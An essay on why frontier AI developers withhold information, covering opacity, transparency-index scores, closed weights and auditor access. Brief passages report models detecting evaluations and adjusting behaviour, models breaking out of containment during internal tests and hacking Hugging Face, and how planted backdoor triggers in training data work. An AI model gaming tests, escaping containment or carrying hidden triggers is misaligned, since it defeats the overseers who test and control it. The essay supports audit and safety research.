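# Frontier AI Lab Secrecy and the Case for Deeper Audit Access

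## Two reasons an AI system can be opaque: secrecy and complexity

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque to anyone who cannot find out how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. The reason may be secrecy, where the owner withholds the system or information about it, as when a lender refuses to reveal how it computes a credit score. It may also be complexity, where nobody, including the owner, can fully explain the system's behaviour even with access to every part of it. For example, a company may publish a language model for anyone to download and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

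The distinction matters a good deal for frontier developers, the companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), outsiders, including insurers, investors and policymakers as well as ordinary users, know little about how these companies build, test and safeguard their systems. Two groups of critics object to this. The accountability community consists of researchers, lawyers and journalists who study the harms of automated decisions and press the systems' owners to answer for them. It was studying credit scores and sentencing software long before chatbots. The safety community consists of researchers concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, including harm from models that pursue aims nobody intended. The accountability community started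 with the problem of secrecy, while the safety community started with complexity, and explaining why requires some vocabulary.

### What a trained model contains

A trained model is a mathematical function containing numbers, called weights, that a computer has adjusted by working through examples. The smallest possible model has a single weight and multiplies its input by that weight. If the weight is 2 and the input is 3, the output is 6. If the training example gives 9 as the right answer, the output is wrong by 3. Developers often measure the error as the square of the difference, which here is (6 − 9)² = 9.

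To improve the model, the training program computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. Here it is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, and the minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller error. The program therefore increases the weight by 18 times a small step size. With a step size of 0.01, the weight becomes 2.18 and the output 6.54, which is closer to the correct value of 9. Training a large model means repeating this correction across billions of weights and an enormous number of examples. A large language model learns in this way to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a passage of text. Programmers don't choose the final weights and can't predict what they will be.

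A large model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, layer after layer as it turns an input into an output. The weights stay the same from one request to the next, but the activations differ with every input, so they are the closest thing to a record of what the model did with a particular question. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model helpful and to make it refuse dangerous requests, but someone else who has the weights can use it to undo those refusals.

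Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send text to the model and receive text back, either through a chat page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or DeepSeek's R1, lets anyone download the weights. The word "open" can mislead, because most of these releases leave out the training data and training code, which stay secret.

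### Three sources of opacity

Many later writers on the subject start from Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, which distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning.

One reason is deliberate secrecy. A company or state conceals how a system works to protect itself, which also makes knowing deception possible, as *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) notes in restating an earlier scheme. The motive need not be sinister. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) describes it as protecting the inventors' intellectual property, but considers this form of opacity unlikely to be removed because companies and governments both have a clear interest in it.

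Another source of opacity is technical illiteracy. Reading code is a specialist skill, so a woman whose loan application was rejected by a program may not understand why even if she receives its complete source code. *The Tyranny of Data?* proposes better education in computing and independent experts who advise the people affected. Auditors can serve as such experts by reading code on behalf of people who lack the skill.

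The last source of opacity is the scale of machine learning and the way it works. Training adjusts a vast number of parameters together in whatever way reduces the error. Nothing in this process forces the model to use the few meaningful concepts that people reason with, so a person can see every number in it and still have no understandable explanation of how it works.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) divides opacity from complexity into two parts. The first is practical. A model may be understandable in principle to a competent reader but have too many weights and connections to inspect in full. For example, the language model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025, has about 120 billion weights. Someone who read one per second without sleeping would finish in about 3,800 years. Reading faster would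 not help much, because the system has formed its own patterns from the data, which leaves some opacity in principle too. A programmer's code has named variables, comments and a purpose for each line, and the file of weights has none of these.

The remedies proposed a decade ago do not carry over well to frontier models. *The Tyranny of Data?* recommended replacing uninterpretable models with simpler ones, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. That is sensible for a tool that ranks loan applicants, but nobody has a simple formula that writes working software or answers legal questions, so following the advice for a frontier model would mean not using one. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* proposed building the capacity to explain into the systems. Language models do produce fluent explanations on request, but these tend not to be faithful to the reasoning that produced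 the answer, according to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction. It separates "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, from "standard" opacity, which comes from how the system processes data. It also adds a "deep" kind, which concerns what data might reveal under new methods or when combined with further data, and which bears mostly on privacy. The chapter cites Burrell, so it is not independent confirmation. "Shallow" is a good word for secrecy because one decision by the owner could end it, though that does not mean secrecy is easy to remove.

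### Pasquale's case against secrecy

In *The Black Box Society*, Frank Pasquale (2015) argues that such decisions go the wrong way and that firms profit when they do. Pasquale, a law professor, wrote about the algorithms that govern search results, finance and personal reputation. His title plays on two senses of "black box", an aircraft's flight recorder and a device whose workings nobody outside can see. The firms he describes fit both senses, because they gather detailed records of people's lives and use them to decide who gets credit or a job interview, while those people learn almost nothing about the firms.

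Pasquale argues that secrecy benefits the firms that keep it, because self-serving and reckless conduct is common and easy to hide in code that is protected from view both by law and in practice. Underfunded regulators may have found only a fraction of this conduct, even after billions of dollars in fines. He objects to double standards as much as to hidden code. Times Higher Education's review of *The Black Box Society* quotes his conclusion about internet and finance firms, which now set the standards by which everyone else is judged: "It's time to set higher standards for them."

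Two parts of Pasquale's argument are relevant to AI developers. First, he assumes that somebody inside the firm knows, or could easily find out, what the system does and why, and he objects to the firm keeping that knowledge to itself. Second, he sees transparency as only a first step toward a society in which the key decisions of important firms are fair and open to criticism, so a published formula would not satisfy him if nobody had the standing to challenge it.

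### The safety community's worry

The safety community's central worry is that even a developer with the weights, the training data and every activation may be unable to tell reliably what the trained model will pursue.

Training corrects a model's outputs but does not directly install a purpose, so models with different internal arrangements can give the same outputs on every training example. Two models might both answer honestly throughout training, one because it has acquired something like a settled disposition to report the truth, and the other because it has acquired a disposition to give whatever answers the graders approve of, and the graders approved of honesty. They may behave differently when the truth is unwelcome and nobody is checking. The difference between them exists somewhere in their weights, but researchers have no dependable method for finding it. Interpretability, the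 field that tries to explain models from their internal numbers, works on this problem and has partial results.

Most actual assurance about AI models rests on observed behaviour, much as people trust human colleagues on their track records without reading their neurons. But a track record is a good guide only when the future resembles the past and when the model would have behaved the same way unobserved. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens the second condition. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives it as a main reason why frontier models are a different kind of governance problem. The paper argues that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to weights and training logs does not resolve this.

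Pasquale attributes opacity to owners who understand their systems and withhold what they know. The AI safety community holds that even the owner may understand a system little better than the public does. In that case, a court order to disclose everything would produce a great deal of material but no explanation of how the system works.

### What disclosure would fix

Three systems show that secrecy and complexity can occur separately or together. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It relies on criminal history and some demographic proxies, and its maker keeps the method a trade secret. Rost thinks any reviewer with statistical training could understand and assess its reasoning if given access. The other two systems are an open-weight language model and a closed frontier model like those behind ChatGPT.

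| System | Why outsiders cannot explain it | What disclosure alone would fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary risk score with a simple formula (COMPAS) | Secrecy: the owner withholds the formula | Nearly all of the opacity; a statistician could trace any score to its inputs | The argument over whether the score is fair and should count in court |
| Open-weight language model (gpt-oss-120b) | Complexity: the weights are public, and nobody can read its behaviour off them | Little, since the weights are out already; the training data would help to trace some faults | What the model will do in situations that nobody has tested |
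| Closed frontier model | Secrecy and complexity together | The gap between outsiders and the developer | Everything that the developer itself cannot explain |

The top row needs a qualification, because secrecy did not stop outsiders from finding fault with COMPAS. Rost recounts that the news organisation ProPublica documented that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged as high-risk. Outsiders can measure a tool's errors without seeing its formula, by comparing its scores with what later happened. Disclosing the formula would also reveal the reason for the disparity, such as which inputs drive it, and so give people a way to contest or repair it.

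Rost ranks six governance arrangements, from sentencing tools to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, by how far the AI system's capabilities exceed those of its overseers. At the low end he finds proprietary secrecy, which disclosure can fix. He argues that at the high end this "gives way" to opacity that disclosure does not fix, because the system games its own evaluation or takes part in the governing process. Rost offers this as a hypothesis based on six cases that he rated by himself, and his sample cannot separate the effect of more capable systems from the effect of weaker institutions. A larger problem is that secrecy seems to persist at the high end, with complexity added to it, since frontier developers withhold weights, training data and internal test results as firmly as the maker of COMPAS withholds its formula.

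If complexity has replaced secrecy as the obstacle to understanding AI systems, demands for disclosure are a distraction, and developers can reasonably reply that outsiders would not understand the models anyway. If secrecy adds to the problem of complexity, that reply fails, because secrecy limits how many people can work on it. A researcher who cannot obtain a model's activations cannot try to explain them. Much of what developers withhold is also as readable as any corporate document, such as lists of data sources and tables of test results.

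### What an auditor can have access to

An audit falls between full publication and full secrecy because the owner shows a few outsiders things it does not show the public. Casper and colleagues define AI audits as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency by assessing how well models and methods meet specific requirements. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" more broadly. In their definition, outsiders rigorously check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards, and the developer gives them deep but secure access to information that the public can't see. Such an audit covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

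Auditors can address two of Burrell's three sources of opacity, secrecy and lack of expertise, because they can see confidential information and know how to interpret it. Brundage and colleagues think public transparency alone is not enough, since many important details are legitimately secret and many mean little to a layperson. How well auditors can deal with the third source, complexity, depends on the kind of access they have. Casper and colleagues borrow most of their terms for the kinds of access from software testing.

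| Access | What the auditor has | One thing the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Put a prepared set of test questions to the model and score the answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | See how close the model came to an answer it withheld, and adjust the next attempt accordingly |
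| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Fine-tune the model to find out whether a harmful ability lies dormant beneath its refusals |
| Outside-the-box | Information about development and deployment: data, code, documents, internal test results | Search the training data for the origin of a fault |

Grey-box access varies in degree. Casper and colleagues place "de facto white-box" access closest to full white-box access, because the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. This is a strong form of structured access, in which people use a model through controlled channels that allow chosen kinds of study without giving them the weights.

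In the table's top three rows, each level of access includes the one above it. Outside-the-box access is separate, because an auditor can have every weight without being able to inspect the training data, or a full set of documents without being able to query the model. Open-weight models, for example, give everyone white-box access but often very little outside-the-box access. Because access takes these different forms, a developer can also truthfully announce that outsiders have examined its model when they have only sent it questions.

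The accountability community's original complaint was about withheld information, because the credit scores and sentencing tools it studied came from private vendors. Safety researchers had less reason to think about secrecy while they could inspect the models they studied and the hard part was understanding them. Casper and colleagues observe that most academic work on evaluating AI systems historically used models whose parameters, data and methods were openly available. Closed frontier models may therefore have brought opacity by secrecy into a field that had mainly dealt with opacity by complexity. Whether this is true depends on what the developers stopped publishing, and on how much of the safety community's problem would remain if they published it again.

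## What frontier developers stopped publishing, and why

Before 2019, laboratories that trained a notable language model usually published a paper about it and often released the weights. OpenAI did both for its first GPT model in 2018. Developers then reduced disclosure in stages over about seven years, and their stated reasons changed.

### From staged release to restricted models

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 8 million web pages, in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019). It released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code because people might use the model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and impersonations.

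OpenAI presented this as an experiment that might be a mistake. It conceded that some researchers could rebuild the model themselves, so withholding it would only limit who had it at first and leave time for discussion. It also quoted its Charter, a statement of principles from the year before, in which it said it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, thought the release strategy could have been much better whether or not the decision was right, because hinting at dangers without backing them up carries its own risks.

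The company then released GPT-2 in stages. A version with 345 million weights came out in May 2019, while partners in AI and security research received the larger versions, and the full model followed in November. In a survey by Cornell University, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the final increase in size added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for any of four ideologies. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. That nine-month record is weak evidence of what a determined group would do, and it applies only to GPT-2. According to OpenAI, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also held back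 the large versions of a similar model, GROVER, during this period.

With GPT-3, OpenAI dropped the staged approach. It sold access through an API, which opened as a private beta on 11 June 2020, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), and it never released the weights. OpenAI explained that selling the technology would help pay for its work. It also said, in remarks VentureBeat quoted at the time, that an API felt "inherently safer" than an open-source model because OpenAI could cut off customers who used it for harassment, spam or radicalisation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 still gave a fairly full description of the model, including its size, 175 billion weights, and its sources of training data with their proportions.

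OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, contained many pages of test scores and a long account of risks and safeguards, but it left out the model's architecture, size and training method, the hardware and amount of computation used, and how the dataset was constructed. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, but did not explain which reason applied to which omission. It said it planned to give more technical detail to additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

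In September 2024 OpenAI began to withhold part of the output as well. Its model o1 writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and users see only a summary. OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. If the company trained the reasoning text to look polite and compliant, the text might stop revealing anything useful about the model's intentions. OpenAI therefore avoids that training and doesn't want customers to read the unfiltered text. This is a real safety argument, but it makes the developer the only party able to do the monitoring. The competitive concern is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Worked reasoning is good material for this.

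By 2025 even safety documents were arriving late or not at all. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, published that May, criticized Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any information about its safety tests, and OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's risks and test results. Both companies had promised the Biden White House to publish reports on all significant new models. For weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had run any safety tests, though some people read the promise as allowing a delay. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

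In 2026 some developers stopped offering their strongest models to everyone who could pay. In September OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and reserved its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported that month in "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools". Other models stay inside the company that made them. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, under the title "Sharing AI progress in mathematics".

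Keeping a model in-house restricts outsiders more than withholding its weights does, because they cannot even query it. An in-house model can still harm people outside the company. In July 2026, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

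### What the Transparency Index measures

The history above follows one company. The best measure of disclosure across the industry is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have compiled three times. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build other products. The researchers write 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what a company discloses, such as the size of its training data or whether it has a whistleblower policy. They then check what the company has disclosed about its flagship model and give a point for each sufficient answer.

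Two members of the team score every answer independently. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that they agreed on 89.4% of answers in 2025 and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then sees its provisional score and can contest it or disclose more, which added nearly 10 points to the average company's score that year. A high score therefore reflects a company's effort in responding as well as its openness, and it does not show that the disclosures are accurate.

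The average was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. Neither the apparent rise nor the apparent fall is a like-for-like comparison.

The 2024 edition kept the same 100 indicators, but the team asked developers to submit reports, whereas in 2023 it had searched for public information itself. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that developers used these reports to disclose new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise.

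The team rewrote the questions for 2025. Only 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 came from altering, splitting or merging old ones. Many became harder. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. Wan and colleagues also relaxed a few questions, for example by asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

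The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the Index for the first time and averaged 21.5. Based on the published scores, the nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six points, compared with 17 for the headline figure. Among those nine, IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72, while the other seven fell by between 2 and 37 points.

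Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. (One passage in Wan and colleagues' paper gives 28, but only 31 fits the published average.) The harder questions must account for some of the drop, but Meta also disclosed less. Its Llama 2 report listed the kinds of request the model should refuse, such as help with terrorism or unqualified medical advice, but Meta published no such list for Llama 4. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta ranked first for transparency in 2023 and OpenAI second, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second to last.

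The most reliable evidence of decline comes from the few questions that stayed the same. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had reported a training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) but reported nothing in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power. The French company Mistral had an open-weight flagship model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies approached in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025.

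So developers became less transparent between 2024 and 2025, though probably by less than the headline suggests. The evidence is clearer on what they withhold than on how much the total score has changed. This table gives the percentage of points that Wan and colleagues awarded in seven areas, for all 13 companies and for six of them.

| Area | Average | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | DeepSeek | IBM |
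|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 44 | 100 |
| How the company acquired its data | 31 | 8 | 25 | 33 | 33 | 17 | 100 |
| Risks and risk tests | 32 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| How the company releases and updates the model | 69 | 63 | 75 | 88 | 50 | 63 | 100 |
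| Acceptable use policy | 69 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

Companies disclose their rules for customers but withhold what they used to build their models and what effects the models have had. All 13 publish terms of use and a change log. None discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports scores, so a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects capability or training on the test material. Twelve companies publish capability scores, but only four of them tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores sell the product, while disclosing risks could invite lawsuits.

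The IBM column shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions, but it shows less about what a frontier developer would lose by answering them. IBM put the total cost of one 8-billion-weight Granite model at about $10 million, and few people are trying to copy Granite. IBM also sells to businesses that want assurances about data before they buy.

### Disclosures in the other direction

Some moves since 2019 have been toward openness. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had cut into OpenAI's lead, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025). That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights but kept its flagship models closed.

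The law now requires some disclosure. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, and the European Union's AI Act also requires a summary. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only a few summaries to assess in March 2026, mostly from small open-source projects, and none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. It reviewed five, of which four passed. xAI sued California over the law, lost its request to block enforcement, and appealed, according to *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026). *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that such summaries will not make developers accountable while the practices, standards and rationales that shape their systems stay hidden.

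In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, each published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. METR's investigators studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning. The reports gave outsiders more detail than they usually get about a failure inside a frontier developer, though it took a break-in at another company to prompt them. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company for a time. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the two companies were still negotiating in October over what those evaluators could publish. In both cases, the company shows selected outsiders information it would once have published for everyone.

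### The safety case for closed weights

The safety argument for withholding weights starts from the fact that a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after release cannot withdraw or correct the copies people have already made. A company that serves its model through an API can suspend one customer or shut the model down for everyone. OpenAI made this point about GPT-3 in 2020.

Another part of the argument is that anyone who has the weights can undo the model's refusals by fine-tuning it further. Developers also use filters to screen requests and staff to look for suspicious accounts, but these defences work only when the model runs on the developer's own servers.

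Finally, whoever gets the weights gets the abilities without the cost of training. In July 2026, Transformer gave this as a reason to worry about Chinese developers, whose safety practices it considers much worse than American ones and whose habit of releasing weights could spread dangerous capabilities to non-state groups. Theft has the same effect as release, so the argument requires good security as well as a refusal to publish. The public record on security is patchy. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including a commitment to protect model weights. Wan and colleagues cite a finding that 11 of them had published nothing about how they protected weights by the end of 2024. By 2025, 8 of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed their measures against theft.

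All of this seems right to me, but it is unclear how much withholding achieves when others are building similar models. In May 2019 OpenAI released the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 partly because many others could already train something comparable. By the same reasoning, keeping a frontier model's weights private delays the spread of its abilities until somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model, which may take only months. That time can be valuable, for example for repairing software before attackers have a tool that finds its flaws, but people can use it only if they know what is coming. The case for withholding weights is therefore also a reason to publish test results promptly.

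### What the safety case leaves out

A developer who accepts every step of that argument has a good reason to keep the weights from the public, but the argument doesn't justify withholding descriptions of data, test results or access for auditors.

Publishing a list of data sources does not let anyone run the model or remove its safeguards. Test results reveal even less. IBM's report to the Index includes scores for how well a Granite model resists producing seven kinds of harmful content, such as 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information, and these scores are unlikely to help an attacker. Publishing full test materials is riskier, because people could misuse prompts that reliably extract dangerous answers. A developer can publish the scores and an outline of the method, and share the prompts with only a few people.

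OpenAI preferred an API in 2020 because it could adjust or end access, and it can do the same for an auditor with structured access. It could not do so for an auditor who had their own copy of the weights, but few auditors need one.

Developers reply, with good reason, that small disclosures add up. Google made this argument most fully to the Index when it declined to reveal how much computation it had used. It said the number alone might be harmless, but together with the number of weights, the architecture and a summary of the training data, it could give competitors an idea of Google's approach and help "bad actors" work out more. Google also warned that attackers who knew its data sources could poison them by planting text for the next model to learn from. Developers raise a similar objection to California's law. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* explains that they regard the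 choice and processing of data as their "secret recipe" and fear that detailed summaries would let rivals reverse-engineer it.

GPT-2 gives this reply some support. OpenAI withheld the dataset but explained that it had collected pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes or so. Within months, two young computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, used this description to rebuild the dataset and trained their own model of the same size. A sentence or two about data was enough to help people who could find the computing power. A frontier model costs far more to reproduce, but some of those who would like to copy one also have far more money.

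The argument for secrecy is strongest for training methods and computing figures, which a well-funded rival could use. It is weaker for a rough description of training data, since developers are already known to crawl the web, and it gives almost no reason to withhold the overlap between training data and tests. If any fact might be the last one an attacker needs, a developer can also withhold anything, and outsiders cannot check its judgement. Google and Anthropic do not apply the reasoning consistently. Both disclose enough about their protection against theft to earn the Index's point for it, although an attacker would presumably find that more useful than figures on energy use.

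Much of the secrecy is for commercial rather than safety reasons. Anthropic's entry in the Index uses the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, stating that the information is proprietary and kept private to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property". This is a legitimate reason. Developers spend enormous sums on models that rivals can partly copy by distillation, a practice that senior Trump administration officials called "stealing" when they accused Chinese firms of it in July 2026. A developer that believes its rivals are less careful can also argue that helping them is dangerous, which makes the commercial and safety reasons hard to separate.

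Competition explains why no company wants to disclose first. It is a weaker argument against a rule that binds all of them, because each company that must reveal its data sources also learns everyone else's, although developers in countries without such a rule would gain. It also does not explain secrecy toward an auditor bound by confidentiality, unless the auditor leaks. Reuters found that companies worry embedded evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals. A person with knowledge of past dealings said that what laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. That overlap is the most serious difficulty for outside audits, but it calls for rules on conduct and conflicts of interest and does not show that auditors should see less.

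Developers also have a legal motive for secrecy, which they mention less often. Several are defending copyright lawsuits over training data, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues think the litigation discourages openness about data, and Blankvoort and colleagues attribute the growing secrecy to a wish to avoid liability as well as to gain a competitive advantage. Saying nothing may be sound legal advice for such a company, but its silence protects it from the people whose work it may have used and does not benefit the public.

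### How far open-weight models can stand in

Researchers who can't access the internals of a closed model can study an open one without asking permission and publish everything they find. Open models work well for developing methods and for answering general questions about how language models learn. For example, researchers can first develop a technique for detecting deception in an open model's activations, and others can download the same model to check the result.

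Studying open-weight models works less well as a substitute for examining a particular closed model. Models with different training data and fine-tuning behave differently, so a reassuring finding about DeepSeek-R1 may not hold for Claude or GPT. The products that people use also include hidden instructions, filters and monitoring that no open-weight release contains.

Open-weight models also tend to trail the best closed ones by some months. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was good enough to alarm Washington in July 2026, but Transformer judged that it lagged American frontier models. SiliconANGLE's report on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 models put Kimi K3 at 44 in September on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58. This gap matters most for safety research. If a dangerous ability appears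 first in the strongest models, only closed models will have it for a time, and outside scrutiny would be most useful during that period.

Developers also withhold details of their training data. Wan and colleagues found that the five developers with open-weight flagships scored better on average than the eight with closed ones, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the most prominent of the five, averaged only about 30. All three disclose how much data they used, but not its mix of languages or subjects. Only IBM releases code that lets outsiders train and run its model, and only IBM describes its data fully enough for others to reproduce it.

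As a result, no developer offers researchers both full documentation and the strongest open performance in one model. Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples requires a fully documented model such as Granite, or the Swiss project Apertus, whose data summary Blankvoort and colleagues graded highest, but these are some way from the frontier. Developers of the most capable open models release the weights with little account of how they were produced.

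The supply of good open-weight models is not secure either. The Trump administration was considering sanctions on companies that distil American models, which might push Moonshot to change its practices. Transformer described the Chinese practice of releasing weights as holding only "for now". Mistral has already moved from an open flagship model to a closed one, and a researcher who had built a programme on its best model would have had to start again with another developer's.

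## What undisclosed training data and methods hide

Most releases, open and closed alike, leave out records that the developer accumulates over several stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, most of it from the web. Next comes human feedback, in which people compare or grade the model's answers and further training pushes it toward the kind they preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developer also has the code that ran these stages and the results of its own tests.

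Both communities that object to opacity have questions about every one of these records, and an outsider without the records cannot answer them.

| Record | A question for the accountability community | A question for the safety community |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Does it include someone's medical details, an artist's drawings or images of abuse? | Does it include test questions, or text that an attacker planted? |
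| Human feedback | Who were the raters, and what did the company tell them to prefer? | Did raters reward pleasing answers over true ones? |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks and rewards | Did the rewards favour keeping users talking over helping them? | Could the model score well by cheating, and how often did it? |
| Code | Did the cleaning step drop text in some dialects? | Did the filters that the company describes actually run? |
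| Internal test results | Did the company know about a bias before release? | What could the model do with its safeguards switched off? |

### What open datasets let outsiders find

A few developers have published their data, which lets researchers answer such questions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a collection of web text that Google had assembled to train language models. They found questions from public tests in it, which could inflate the scores of any model trained on C4. They also found that a filter that dropped pages containing words on a blocklist had removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. Access to one dataset let them find problems that matter both to people who measure models' abilities and to people who study discrimination.

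The best-known audits examined image datasets. LAION, a German non-profit, published lists of links to web images with their captions, which developers used to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In 2021 Abeba Birhane and colleagues searched a version with 400 million entries and found pornography, depictions of rape and racist slurs. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory checked a version with more than 5 billion entries, partly by comparing images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material. He reported more than 3,000 suspected cases, of which outside bodies confirmed about 1,000. LAION took the dataset down and later issued a cleaned version. Casper and colleagues cite both audits as cases where auditors found material that others had overlooked in widely used data.

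Testing the image generators would have been a poor substitute for checking their training data, because a generator that never produces an illegal image may still have trained on many of them. *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026), which defends California's disclosure law, notes that Thiel was also concerned about repeated copies of the same picture because they reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. Outsiders cannot run Thiel's check on a closed developer's data.

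Privacy and copyright raise the same difficulty. Models sometimes recite passages from their training text, including, according to the brief, private email addresses and phone numbers. The brief also cites the New York Times's complaint against OpenAI, which contains near-verbatim excerpts from the newspaper's articles. A recited passage is strong evidence that the model trained on it, but a model may also have trained on text it never recites, so an author whose book never appears in a chatbot's answers has learned almost nothing about whether the company used it. Courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted work is lawful, and Casper and colleagues think auditors may need the data itself to assess that.

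### What safety testers cannot rule out

Test questions that leak into training data can inflate a model's score. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of question, but its training data included 20 questions from a 100-question test, along with their answers. It would get those 20 right from memory and solve about 48 of the other 80, for a score of about 68. An outsider couldn't tell those eight extra points from a real improvement. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses the overlap between its training data and test questions.

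If descriptions of well-known deception tests leak into a model's training data, the model may learn what a good answer looks like and appear better behaved than it is. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised a related concern about the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those rates might have reflected good conduct, memorised tests or the model's awareness that it was being evaluated. Charnock and colleagues think full internal evaluation reports and transcripts could help separate these explanations.

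A planted trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find. An attacker puts documents on the web in which an odd phrase is followed by a certain kind of behaviour, such as insecure code, and hopes that a developer trains a model on them. The model then behaves normally until somebody types the phrase. If the phrase is any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and ordinary testing will almost certainly miss it. An auditor with the data can look for a rare phrase that keeps appearing beside the same strange behaviour, though this is still hard because the data contains trillions of words and a careful attacker would vary the wording.

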